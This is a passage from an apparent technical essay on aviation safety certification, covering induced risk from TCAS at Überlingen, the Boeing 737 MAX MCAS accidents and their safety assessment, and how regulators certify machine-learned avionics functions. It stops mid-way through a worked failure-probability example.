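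So the TCAS advice would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it, and the controller's instruction would have prevented it if TCAS had been absent. The collision therefore counts as induced under the definition above. This does not mean that TCAS was mainly to blame, since the classification only compares the outcomes with and without TCAS.

### Correcting the reversal logic

TCAS version 7, which both aircraft carried, could reverse its advice during an encounter. If it had told the Boeing to climb while the Tupolev kept descending, the aircraft might have missed each other. But the logic allowed a reversal only under several conditions, one of which was that the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. At Überlingen, the aircraft descended almost together, and eight seconds before the collision they were still less than 100 feet apart. The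 designers included the conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less.

Espindle and colleagues recount that European analysts had found this weakness through modelling in 2000. It probably also contributed to a near collision over Japan in January 2001. A proposed correction existed before the Überlingen accident. When Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the accident with that correction, TCAS reversed its advice, and the aircraft passed safely if the Boeing's crew followed the new instruction.

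Version 7.1 included a later form of the correction. It also replaced the spoken advice "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by changing their vertical speed in the wrong direction. In encounters where one crew ignored its advice, version 7.1 lowered the risk ratio from 9.85% to 9.61%, and nearly all of that reduction came from lower induced risk.

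In the same situation, the new version prevented about 187 near collisions per billion flight hours that the old one would have allowed, but it created about six that the old one would have avoided. That ratio of roughly 30 to 1 is a good reason to upgrade. Still, testing a correction only on the accident that prompted it would be a mistake, because the test could miss near collisions that the correction creates.

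Three months after the accident, the investigators themselves asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS advice even when a controller contradicts it. This was at least as important as the software change, because even with version 7.1, the risk ratio is about six times as high when one crew does not respond as when both do.

### Equipment failure and faulty logic

An analyst applying 25.1309(b) to TCAS would consider at least two failure conditions, loss of the system and false advice. Loss removes a backup but does not by itself endanger the aircraft. Airliners carry only one TCAS unit, and at the time of Überlingen an airline could fly for up to ten days with it out of service. False advice is more serious because it can send a crew towards another aircraft.

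The published ratios allow a rough comparison between loss of the equipment and pilots' failure to respond to it. If each aircraft's TCAS were out of action 1% of the time and every crew with a working unit obeyed it, the American ratio would rise from 1.59% to about 1.8%. In the earlier example, the ratio rose to 8.1% when crews ignored one advisory in five. Better compliance would therefore reduce the risk much more than more reliable electronics would.

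Induced risk doesn't fit well into the failure analysis. The old reversal logic arguably contained an error in its requirements, so an analyst could list its effects as a failure condition. But some induced risk would remain even if the designers made no mistakes, because no logic can predict every manoeuvre another pilot might make. The climbing jet in the earlier example involves neither a failure nor an obvious error.

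The American model estimates that if every aircraft had TCAS 7.1 and every crew responded to it, TCAS would induce about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ near collisions per flight hour. Even if only one in ten ended in an actual collision (an illustrative figure), the rate would be 16 times the usual limit for a catastrophic failure condition. TCAS is acceptable because its risk is judged against the risk of flying without it. The same model estimates that without TCAS there would be about 5 × 10⁻⁵ near collisions per flight hour, some 300 times the induced rate.

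### Who accepts the induced risk

The case for accepting TCAS is strong because its induced risk falls largely on the people it protects. No passenger can tell before a flight whether TCAS will save their aircraft or endanger it, but it is far more likely to save it. Even people in aircraft without TCAS benefit when other aircraft avoid them. The case would be much weaker if the induced risk fell on people who didn't receive the protection.

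Authorities make this choice for passengers by requiring airlines to carry TCAS, as the United States has done since 1993. Pilots also give up some discretion. The BFU argued that a pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS can provide. This argument is persuasive on a dark night with 36 seconds left, but less so when the pilot can clearly see the other aircraft.

A net benefit does not excuse a harm that the designers could reasonably remove. The old version of TCAS prevented far more near collisions than it caused, which justified keeping it in service but not leaving a known weakness in the reversal logic once a tested correction was available. Authorities should therefore assess induced risk separately, as well as total risk.

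### ACAS X and its neural networks

The newer system, ACAS X, replaces many of TCAS's hand-written rules with a calculation. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, developed an early form of the approach. Engineers build a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave, then assign costs to bad outcomes, with a very high cost for a near collision and lower ones for unnecessary alerts and reversals. For each situation, a computer works out the expected cost of every possible advisory:

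expected cost = immediate cost + average future cost, assuming the best advice from then on.

The results go into a large table. In flight, the unit looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty. It coordinates with other aircraft, including those that still use TCAS.

The costs make the designers' trade-offs explicit. If a near collision costs 10,000 units and an alert costs 10, an alert is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of a near collision by more than 0.1 percentage points. But this calculation gives an induced near collision the same cost as an unresolved one, so engineers using it would choose System B over System A in the earlier example unless they added a penalty for induced risk.

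According to ICAO, simulations of ACAS Xa, the version for large airliners, showed about 20% fewer near collisions than with TCAS 7.1, as well as fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur when the aircraft are safely and intentionally separated, so fewer alerts would be a considerable gain. The ICAO Council adopted standards for ACAS Xa in March 2022.

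The tables are too large to store easily on certified aircraft computers, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce them in less memory. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that networks alone do not reproduce the data exactly. If a table had 100 million entries and a network matched 99.9% of them, 100,000 would still be wrong. Some of these errors might be harmless because the two advisories have nearly the same cost, but others could replace a climb with a descent.

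One proposed solution, Safety Net, combines the networks with other components to save memory while keeping the data correct. The developers would still have to show that the combination works across the range of situations that may arise, which is part of what EASA calls learning assurance. A perfect copy of the table would give the same advice, including any that induces a near collision, so the encounter simulations remain necessary.

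## The Boeing 737 MAX flight control function MCAS

Unlike a collision avoidance unit, which only advises pilots, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX moved a control surface itself. It did so in response to false readings from a single sensor in two crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had listed unwanted MCAS operation in its safety assessment years earlier, but judged the effects tolerable because it assumed pilots would quickly correct them.

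### What MCAS was for and how it grew

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG. At a high angle of attack, when the wings meet the air at a steep angle, the engines and their casings tend to push the nose up further. When a pilot pulls into a tight turn, the control column might then not get heavier as quickly as it should, which makes it easy to pull too hard. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal stabilizer to lower the nose.

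Official accounts of this purpose differ in emphasis. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), describes MCAS as an improvement to handling. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes it as a way to keep handling consistent with earlier 737s. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the aircraft might not have met the rules on manoeuvring without a function of this kind. These accounts are compatible, but a function sounds much more important when it is described as necessary for certification than when it is described as making a new aircraft feel familiar.

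Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT (2019), explains in its report on the first crash that MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

1. One of two flight control computers read the angle of attack from the sensor on its own side of the nose. The computers took turns from one flight to the next.
2. If the angle exceeded a threshold, which varied with speed, the computer moved the stabilizer nose-down.
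3. Once the angle had fallen far enough, the computer moved the stabilizer back.
4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the angle still read high five seconds later, MCAS started again.

On other 737s, pulling the column back stops the stabilizer from moving nose-down. MCAS had to move the stabilizer nose-down while the pilot pulled, so Boeing disabled this cutout whenever MCAS was active. The change removed a protection that experienced 737 pilots might have relied on.

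Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, with a maximum movement of 0.6 degrees. In flight tests, the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in March 2016. The next table uses the JATR's rate of 0.27 degrees per second.

| Version | Largest single movement | Time to complete it | Movement in 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 design | 0.6° | 2.2 s | 0.6° |
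| 2016 design, high speed | 0.65° | 2.4 s | 0.65° |
| 2016 design, low speed | 2.5° | 9.3 s | 1.1° |

The last column matters because the assessment assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds. In the 2012 design, MCAS reached its own limit before then, so a slower response did not allow more movement. In the 2016 design at low speed, how far the stabilizer moved depended on the pilot's reaction, which made the pilots part of the protection against a false reading. Two full movements with no correction add up to 5 degrees, more than the 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel available from the stabilizer's centred position.

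### Three flights with a false angle of attack

The Lion Air aircraft that crashed had flown with the same fault the day before and landed safely. Mechanics in Denpasar had replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor, and on the next flight the new sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the right side.

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 October 2018 | 29 October 2018 | 10 March 2019 |
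| Left sensor above right | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| First automatic movement | 10 s | 10 s | 9 s |
| Crew's response | Trimmed back several times, then switched off electric trim | Trimmed back more than 20 times, the last few incompletely | Switched off electric trim with the nose still trimmed down |
| Outcome | Landed in Jakarta | All 189 people died | All 157 people died |

On all three flights, the false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall. The captain's and first officer's speed and altitude displays disagreed, and alerts appeared. The stabilizer began to move only after the crew retracted the flaps.

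The first crew had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, who noticed that the aircraft was diving. The captain later realised that the stabilizer was moving by itself and set the cutout switches, which disconnect its electric motor. When he reconnected it, the movement resumed almost at once, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed with a hand wheel. The stick shaker ran for about 96 minutes, until landing. The crew reported the disagreeing displays and a warning light. The engineer in Jakarta worked on the air-pressure system and an electrical connector before releasing the aircraft.

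On flight 610, the crew extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, which would have made MCAS inactive, and then retracted them. MCAS moved the stabilizer more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The pilots opposed each movement with the trim switches but did not fully cancel the last few.

The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, but only after MCAS had left the aircraft badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling hard on the control column. The hand wheel gets harder to turn as speed and mistrim increase. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again and the nose dropped.

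Investigators agree on most of this sequence but disagree about responsibility. The Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). The Ethiopian report attributed the second crash to repeated MCAS commands caused by a false angle of attack (quoted in AeroInside, *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). French and American investigators criticised that report (AviationPros, 2023, *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*). The French summary, BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, lists inappropriate crew actions alongside MCAS. The NTSB thought an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and had given the Ethiopian investigators evidence for this.

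The criticism of the crew may be justified, but it is a weak defense of the design. A bird strike is an ordinary hazard for an external sensor, and the safety assessment assumed that crews would respond well.

### What the safety assessment covered

Boeing did its first functional hazard assessment of MCAS in a simulator in late 2012. The assessment covered several hazards, including the two below, and Boeing reviewed them when it expanded MCAS in 2016.

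| Failure condition in normal flight | 2012 rating | 2016 rating |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS operates when it should not, up to its full authority | Major | Major |
| MCAS operates when it should not, for the equivalent of three seconds | Major | Major |

Boeing had identified the right failure condition. In 2016, pilots in the simulator rated the new 2.5-degree movement at low speed as minor. Boeing kept the overall rating at major because the effects at high speed were worse, and the high-speed authority had barely changed. It did not repeat the three-second case in the simulator at low speed, because MCAS would not reach its full low-speed authority in three seconds.

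Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions, which it used for flight controls on all its models:

- Pilots readily recognise an unwanted control movement and can oppose it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Opposing it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot immediately trims away any increased force on the column, or changes the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
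- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised.

The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three to react. The JATR found no studies to support these numbers and traced the three seconds to a time when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which malfunction is coming. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer times, even for events the pilots expected.

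To test the hazard, Boeing made the simulator's stabilizer move as MCAS would move it. The pilots felt the column get heavier, saw the trim wheel turn and noticed the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate a false angle of attack, so the pilots did not have to deal with a stick shaker or with disagreeing speed and altitude readings. Boeing said it was assessing the pilots' response to unwanted MCAS operation, regardless of its cause.

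That reasoning has some merit, since a functional hazard assessment is supposed to start with effects and consider causes later. But here the cause, a false reading, had other effects too, and the pilots faced all of them at once. The assessment measured how well pilots handled one effect in isolation.

Repeated activations caused a similar problem. Boeing reasoned that several were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the trim after each. It expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement as a runaway stabilizer, for which they had a procedure. But in the accidents, the stabilizer moved, stopped when the pilots trimmed, and moved again five seconds later. The 737's ordinary speed trim function also moves the stabilizer automatically, most often during takeoff and climb, so some automatic movement then would have seemed normal.

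### The single sensor and the rating of major

The single sensor was acceptable under a rating of major because the strict treatment of single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions. One sensor can meet the failure rate limit for a major condition, about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, without being compared with the other. The JATR found that MCAS had no voting between sensors and no limit on its authority that matched the severity of its effects.

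The rating also demanded a great deal of the pilots. Suppose, for illustration, that false activation occurs at 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and that the aircraft crashes whenever the crew mishandles it. To keep such crashes to the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, crews could mishandle it in no more than

10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴

of cases, or one in 10,000. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a single crash. A few sessions in a simulator could not come close. Of the three crews who met the fault in service, two lost their aircraft. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, but an assumption of one in 10,000 would make that result extremely surprising.

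For some conditions outside the normal range of flight, Boeing rated false activation as hazardous, which carries a limit of 10⁻⁷. It counted a probability of 10⁻³ that the aircraft would be in that part of its range, so the system's own failure probability could be as high as 10⁻⁴:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷.

The JATR objected that the 10⁻³ figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this calculation. But rating the failure as major in normal flight was the more consequential mistake, because both crashes began in ordinary climbs after takeoff.

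Boeing examined false angles of attack in a separate analysis of multiple failures, using the worst case, in which one sensor fails completely and the other gives a false reading. That combination was already catastrophic before MCAS existed, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. Boeing did not fully examine the less severe case of a false reading from one sensor, although it was much more likely and MCAS had made it far more dangerous. The FAA's later review, FAA (2021), lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

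### An incomplete description of the function

The FAA received an outdated description of MCAS. The JATR found that certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment did not mention the extension to low speeds. The documented safety analysis stopped at revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing recorded its 2016 review of the hazard ratings in its requirements document, but the review did not lead to a new system safety assessment.

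Even the accurate information about MCAS was hard to assemble, because it was spread across many separate documents that Boeing had revised from the 737 NG. The panel noted that the intended function, the architecture and the connections to other systems were "not directly visible to the FAA in a straightforward manner". Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already had a version of it. But MCAS used the stabilizer, which is normally used to trim the aircraft, to change how the control column felt. The JATR believed that FAA specialists who understood this would have asked for a separate study, which would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

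Pilots received even less information. A draft of the crew manual described MCAS, but Boeing removed the description in early 2016, around the time it expanded the function. The FAA group that decided what training pilots needed was therefore not fully aware of MCAS either. The FAA's guidance on cockpit equipment calls for a detailed statement of intended function. A statement that detailed for MCAS would have had to explain that it relied on one sensor, that it could start again after a pilot had trimmed, and that pulling the column would not stop it. Anyone reading those three facts together might well have asked what would happen if the sensor were wrong.

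Another item, the "AOA DISAGREE" message, plainly did not work as Boeing intended. It was supposed to appear on every MAX when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds, but the supplier's software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided that the message was not necessary for safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020. Lion Air had not bought the display, so its crews never saw the message. The message's checklist contained no action for crews to take, but the message could have pointed the mechanics to the sensor.

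### How far 25.1302 applied to a derivative aircraft

The FAA approved the MAX in 2017 as an amendment to a type certificate first issued in 1967. Under the changed product rule, an applicant must show that the changes and any areas they affect comply with current requirements. Older requirements may still apply to other parts, and the applicant may claim exceptions.

The rule on equipment used by pilots, 25.1302, formally covered the entire aircraft. The MAX's certification basis lists exceptions for about 40 other rules but none for this one. The FAA had adopted 25.1302 in 2013, after the effective date of Boeing's application, so Boeing had apparently chosen to comply with it. But according to the JATR, Boeing applied it only in part. Boeing did not identify MCAS as needing to comply, and nobody assessed it against the rule or ran human-factors tests on it.

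The FAA's guidance exempts yaw dampers, which run in the background, from the requirement for predictable behaviour. Boeing might have argued that MCAS was similar, but the argument would have been weak because MCAS could move the stabilizer against the pilot. Even with the exemption, MCAS would still have had to meet the rest of the rule, including the requirement to help crews manage their errors.

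Even a trial with five crews would probably have given Boeing good reason to doubt its rating. If half of all crews would fail to respond as assumed when faced with the stick shaker and disagreeing displays, a five-crew trial would have about a 97% chance of including at least one such crew. The trial would have had to begin with a false sensor reading, because a test of normal operation would have missed the problem. The JATR had no concerns when it reviewed the high-speed function without failures.

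The changed product rule made it easy to overlook the connection between MCAS and the angle-of-attack sensors. The sensors were the same as on the 737 NG and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the review of changes even though they affected MCAS. The JATR recommended that applicants also examine areas "affecting a change", which would have included the sensors.

### Failure analysis, description or a gap between them

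One interpretation, supported by strong evidence, is that Boeing simply did the failure analysis badly. The sensor malfunctioned, and Boeing had listed the resulting failure condition but rated its severity wrongly. Standard methods could have found the mistake, since a fault tree can trace a single false reading and analysts were already supposed to consider its effects on the crew under the existing guidance. The remedy also supports this interpretation, because comparing two sensors would have prevented MCAS from acting on the false readings in both accidents.

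Others may put more weight on the poor description of the function. FAA staff could hardly challenge the rating of a 2.5-degree movement when the documents described a smaller one. The JATR believed more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing's own certification unit, which had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45.

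However, a better description might not have been enough. After the first crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that described the effects of a false angle of attack and told crews to use the cutout switches. The NTSB stressed that Boeing had given all MAX operators information about MCAS four months before the Ethiopian crash. The Ethiopian crew used the switches and still lost control, partly because the procedure put too little emphasis on restoring the trim first.

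The third reading is that the harm arose in a gap between the two assessments. Boeing called the hazard "uncommanded" MCAS operation. The NTSB preferred "unintended", which fits the accidents better because the computer issued each command as its requirements specified for the angle it received. The failure analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it at once. The purpose of 25.1302 is to test whether pilots understand and can manage equipment, but Boeing never assessed MCAS under that rule. The assumption went into the severity rating without being adequately tested in either assessment.

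The first reading best explains the immediate defect, and the third best explains how a large, experienced manufacturer came to make it. The gap was mainly in practice, because the failure rule already required analysis of the warnings the crew would receive and the action they had to take. A careful analyst did not need a new rule to simulate the stick shaker. But dividing the work between separate teams and documents made it easier for each team to rely on something nobody had checked.

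### The redesign and the reforms

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and allowed it to fly again in November 2020. According to Boeing, the revised MCAS operates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false high reading, and never moves the stabilizer further than the pilot can counteract with the column. Requiring agreement means that MCAS is lost whenever either sensor gives a wrong reading. Thrust reversers involve the same trade between availability and integrity, but it is easier to accept here because Boeing had rated the loss of MCAS as minor, and the JATR noted no unsafe conditions when it tried high-speed turns without MCAS in a limited simulator session. The panel still questioned whether that rating was suitable for a function the aircraft needed in order to meet handling rules.

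The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in 2019. The main ones were that manufacturers should consider every alert a failure can produce before assuming that pilots will respond correctly, that the FAA should develop validated methods for testing such assumptions, and that aircraft should help crews identify the most urgent action.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose to the FAA the intended functions and failure modes of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. They must do so even if the FAA has delegated the approval. The act also directed the FAA to write rules requiring manufacturers that change an existing design to assess the effects on the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times, and to update the assessment after later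 significant changes. These provisions address the outdated description and the four-second assumption.

Another provision barred the FAA from certifying airliners without modern crew alerting after December 2022. Congress then exempted applications made before the act, so Boeing could keep the older alerting system on the two MAX models still awaiting approval. In return, Boeing must add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker, and airlines must eventually fit both to MAX aircraft already in service.

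The act and the FAA's 2024 revision of 25.1309, which explicitly bans catastrophic single failures, both remain in force in 2026. The ban would stop a design like the original MCAS only if the applicant rated the condition as catastrophic, and that rating still depends on what the applicant assumes about pilots. The FAA's 2024 circular still allows such assumptions within limits, but does not provide the validated method that the NTSB asked for. GAMA's voluntary error analysis is an industry attempt to provide one.

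## Machine-learned functions in aircraft

Engineers wrote the rules that MCAS followed, so investigators could compare each command with its requirement. A machine-learned function contains no such rules. Developers give a computer many examples, and it adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs come close to the right answers. The resulting function, often a neural network, can give a wrong output even when every part works and the code contains no mistakes. Aviation authorities are still deciding how to treat such outputs and are starting with functions whose failure would do limited harm.

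### How a working network gives a wrong answer

A straight line is enough to show the problem. Suppose developers want a program to recommend a cruising altitude from an aircraft's weight, and they have three examples of the best altitude. Training consists of finding the line with the smallest sum of squared errors, which here is

altitude in feet = 57,333 − 300 × weight in tonnes.

| Weight (illustrative) | Best altitude | Altitude on the line | Recommendation, to the nearest 1,000 ft |
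|---|---|---|---|
| 60 t | 39,000 ft | 39,333 ft | 39,000 ft |
| 70 t | 37,000 ft | 36,333 ft | 36,000 ft |
| 80 t | 33,000 ft | 33,333 ft | 33,000 ft |

No straight line fits these examples better by that measure, and the program does the arithmetic correctly. It still recommends an altitude 1,000 feet too low for the 70-tonne aircraft. For a 50-tonne aircraft, which is lighter than any of the examples, it recommends about 42,000 feet, above the maximum for a Boeing 737.

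A neural network has thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, so it can follow a curve much more closely. But training still only reduces the total error over the examples, which doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is accurate. EASA distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty in its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024). Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as having no examples of light aircraft, and developers can reduce it by adding data. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or inconsistent labels, and some of it remains however much data they collect.

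A network can also give a wrong answer in situations where an error is most dangerous. Cofer (2023) describes a check of a Boeing collision avoidance network with Marabou, a tool that tests whether a statement about a network holds over a range of inputs. As the engineers expected, the network always turned the aircraft away from an intruder flying dangerously close in the same direction. However, it did not turn the aircraft away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

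### Poor performance or failure

A network that recommends the wrong altitude in flight would have made the same recommendation on the test bench, given the same inputs. It has arguably not failed under the FAA's definition, because it has not stopped working as intended. One could therefore treat the error as part of the network's fault-free performance, as authorities do when a working automatic landing system touches down short. Industry initially framed the problem this way too. In 2020, a project run by AVSI, an aerospace research consortium, asked how an applicant could show that a machine-learned system meets its intended function in all foreseeable operating conditions.

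The FAA's recent vocabulary also focuses on performance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of the American and European approaches by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from three aerospace companies, gives the FAA's definitions. A model's output is intended behaviour if the input lies within the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the model is meant to work. Output for any other input is unintended behaviour. By this definition, a bad recommendation for an ordinary flight still counts as intended behaviour, though it is an error.

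EASA puts more emphasis on failure than on intended function. It expects the applicant to list the ways a machine-learned component can fail and, where the safety assessment has to be quantitative, to estimate how often each failure will occur. EASA notes that this departs from normal practice, in which software has an assurance level but no failure rate. For a machine-learned component, the rate comes from how often flights produce inputs that the network gets wrong.

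Calling a mistake a failure or a matter of performance makes little difference to its severity rating, because errors as well as failures can cause a failure condition. The label matters more when setting limits on how often mistakes may occur. If developers treat all mistakes as performance and state a single accuracy figure, an altitude that wastes a little fuel counts the same as one the aircraft cannot safely reach. A network could then meet a 99.9% target even if all its mistakes were dangerous. As with automatic landing, developers can solve this by defining each dangerous output separately and limiting how often it may occur, whether or not anyone calls it a failure.

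### The Collins cruise-level network

The Recommended Cruise Level function, made by the avionics company Collins Aerospace, suggests the best altitude for a flight. It uses a compact neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that Collins and the FAA chose a low-criticality function so that they could work out what evidence a neural network needs without exposing flights to much risk. The function has development assurance level D, the level for minor failure conditions, because it only advises the pilot, who always makes the decision.

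Like Boeing's rating of MCAS, that rating depends on what pilots do, but relying on them is much safer here because a bad recommendation does not move the aircraft. The pilot normally has to request the new altitude from air traffic control and then climb or descend to it, which leaves time to notice that the recommendation makes no sense.

Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design and intended use, including its operational design domain. The paper also explained where the training data came from, how Collins had prepared them and how it had trained the network, and it gave test results showing that the trained network met its requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, a document the FAA uses to settle certification questions that its existing guidance does not cover. The agreement applies to several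 of the FAA's technical standard orders, which are minimum standards for types of equipment. Being only one part of a larger system did not reduce the usual assurance requirements for the network.

The FAA has since told industry which characteristics of a trained model it wants applicants' requirements to cover. The right-hand column below illustrates these characteristics for a cruise-level network and does not reproduce Collins's requirements.

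| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Within 1,000 ft of the conventional algorithm in 99% of test cases |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its domain | No recommendation for weights outside the stated range |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | Average fuel penalty below 0.2% |
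| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculation is | 95% confidence in the average fuel penalty |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | 100 kg of extra weight never changes the recommendation by more than 1,000 ft |
| Data completeness | How well the data cover the valid inputs | Examples for every combination of weight band and wind band |

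All six concern the finished model and don't depend on how carefully people worked. An industry engineer quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* similarly argues that companies should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network.

The project is good evidence that the FAA can approve a neural network under its present rules, although one of the three engineers who describe it works for Collins. It is weaker evidence about harder functions, because here the conventional algorithm can supply the right answer for any input, and developers can generate as many test cases as they like. Neural versions of the ACAS X collision avoidance tables have the same advantage. A network that detects runways in camera images has no such reference, so someone must establish the right answer for each image separately.

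### Intent, correctness and innocuity

NASA and the FAA have worked with industry on another way to judge such a function, called Overarching Properties. Standards such as DO-178 list many activities that developers must carry out. Under Overarching Properties, the applicant instead argues directly that the product has three properties. Intent means that the behaviour the developers have defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want. Correctness means that the product behaves as defined, under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the product not required by the defined behaviour has no unacceptable effect.

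Bezzecchi and colleagues do not describe the Collins approval in these terms, but a cruise-level network illustrates them. To show correctness, the developers would compare the network's recommendations with those of the conventional algorithm across the operational design domain. That comparison would not establish intent, because if the algorithm minimises fuel and ignores turbulence, a network that copies it perfectly will send aircraft into rough air to save fuel. The developers would also have to ask pilots and airlines what "best" should mean, and then check that the training examples reflect the answer.

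Innocuity is the hardest of the three to show for a neural network. In a conventional program, engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement, and code that the tests never reach may turn out to be something nobody asked for. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal nothing. Engineers also can't say which requirement a particular number in the network serves. An argument for innocuity therefore has to be about outputs. For example, a few lines of ordinary code could block any recommendation above the aircraft's ceiling, whatever the network calculates.

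Under 25.1301, equipment must suit the function the applicant states. Intent goes further by comparing that function with what people want from the product. Assessing Intent would have been a natural point at which to challenge the load threshold in the A320's spoiler logic. But if people want something harmful, the product can have all three properties and still do harm, unless a safety assessment has added requirements that rule it out.

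Researchers have also applied the properties to a runway alignment system that uses neural networks trained on labelled examples. They found the approach promising but said it needs more work before it can cover different degrees of criticality and autonomy.

### Learning assurance

EASA has stayed closer to conventional development assurance and extended it with what it calls learning assurance. This is planned work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle data it has not seen before, and stay reliable when inputs vary slightly. EASA adds a second V, for data and training, to the V-shaped diagram of conventional development, forming a W.

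Much of the added work concerns data. The applicant divides the examples into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions during development, and a test set for checking the result. The test set must not share any examples with the other two, and for most functions it should ideally come from the real world. If a network reproduces an accurate conventional model, however, EASA allows all of its test data to come from that model.

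The data also have to cover the operational design domain. EASA suggests dividing the range of each operating condition into intervals and counting the examples in every combination. This becomes difficult as the number of conditions grows. One of EASA's sample applications, a landing aid made by Daedalean, finds runways in camera images. Its main operating conditions are altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance from the runway, time of day, weather, brightness and contrast. With ten intervals for each of the eight, there are 10⁸ combinations, and a million images would leave at least 99% of them empty. Many of the empty combinations may be impossible or unimportant, but someone has to decide which. Werner and colleagues observe that EASA gives developers no further guidance on defining the domain, and propose a tabular format for it.

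Unsuitable inputs can reach the network even when the domain is well chosen, for instance when a sensor fails or conditions change. EASA expects the applicant to detect such inputs and to have some other means of keeping the flight safe. A range check on weight and wind would catch many of them for a cruise-level network. No simple check can establish that a camera image is unlike the training images, so EASA suggests a separate program trained to recognise unfamiliar images.

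Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) lists other things a monitor could watch for while a network is in use: unusual patterns of activity inside the network, outputs that break a fixed limit or contradict each other, and unsafe states of the aircraft itself, such as drifting off the runway. Monitoring the aircraft catches dangerous effects whatever their cause, but leaves the least time to react.

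EASA also limits how critical a machine-learned component may be. It will initially accept networks trained on labelled examples only at levels C and D, and those trained without labels only at level D. It will not accept components that keep learning in service. These limits would restrict the landing aid, because it can contribute to failure conditions that EASA's paper rates as high as hazardous, and such conditions normally require level B.

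### From measured error to failure probability

EASA's concept paper outlines nine steps for turning a network's measured error into safety requirements. The following example condenses the steps for a camera-based landing aid. All the figures are illustrative.

The developers first describe the inputs and outputs exactly and decide what counts as a failure. Here the failure mode is guidance that places the runway more than a stated distance from its true position, without warning. Suppose the functional hazard assessment has classified the effect as major, so the limit is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Suppose also that the aircraft makes one approach per hour. The calculation then has four steps.

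1. The network gives badly wrong guidance in 80 of 100,000 independent test approaches, a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁴.
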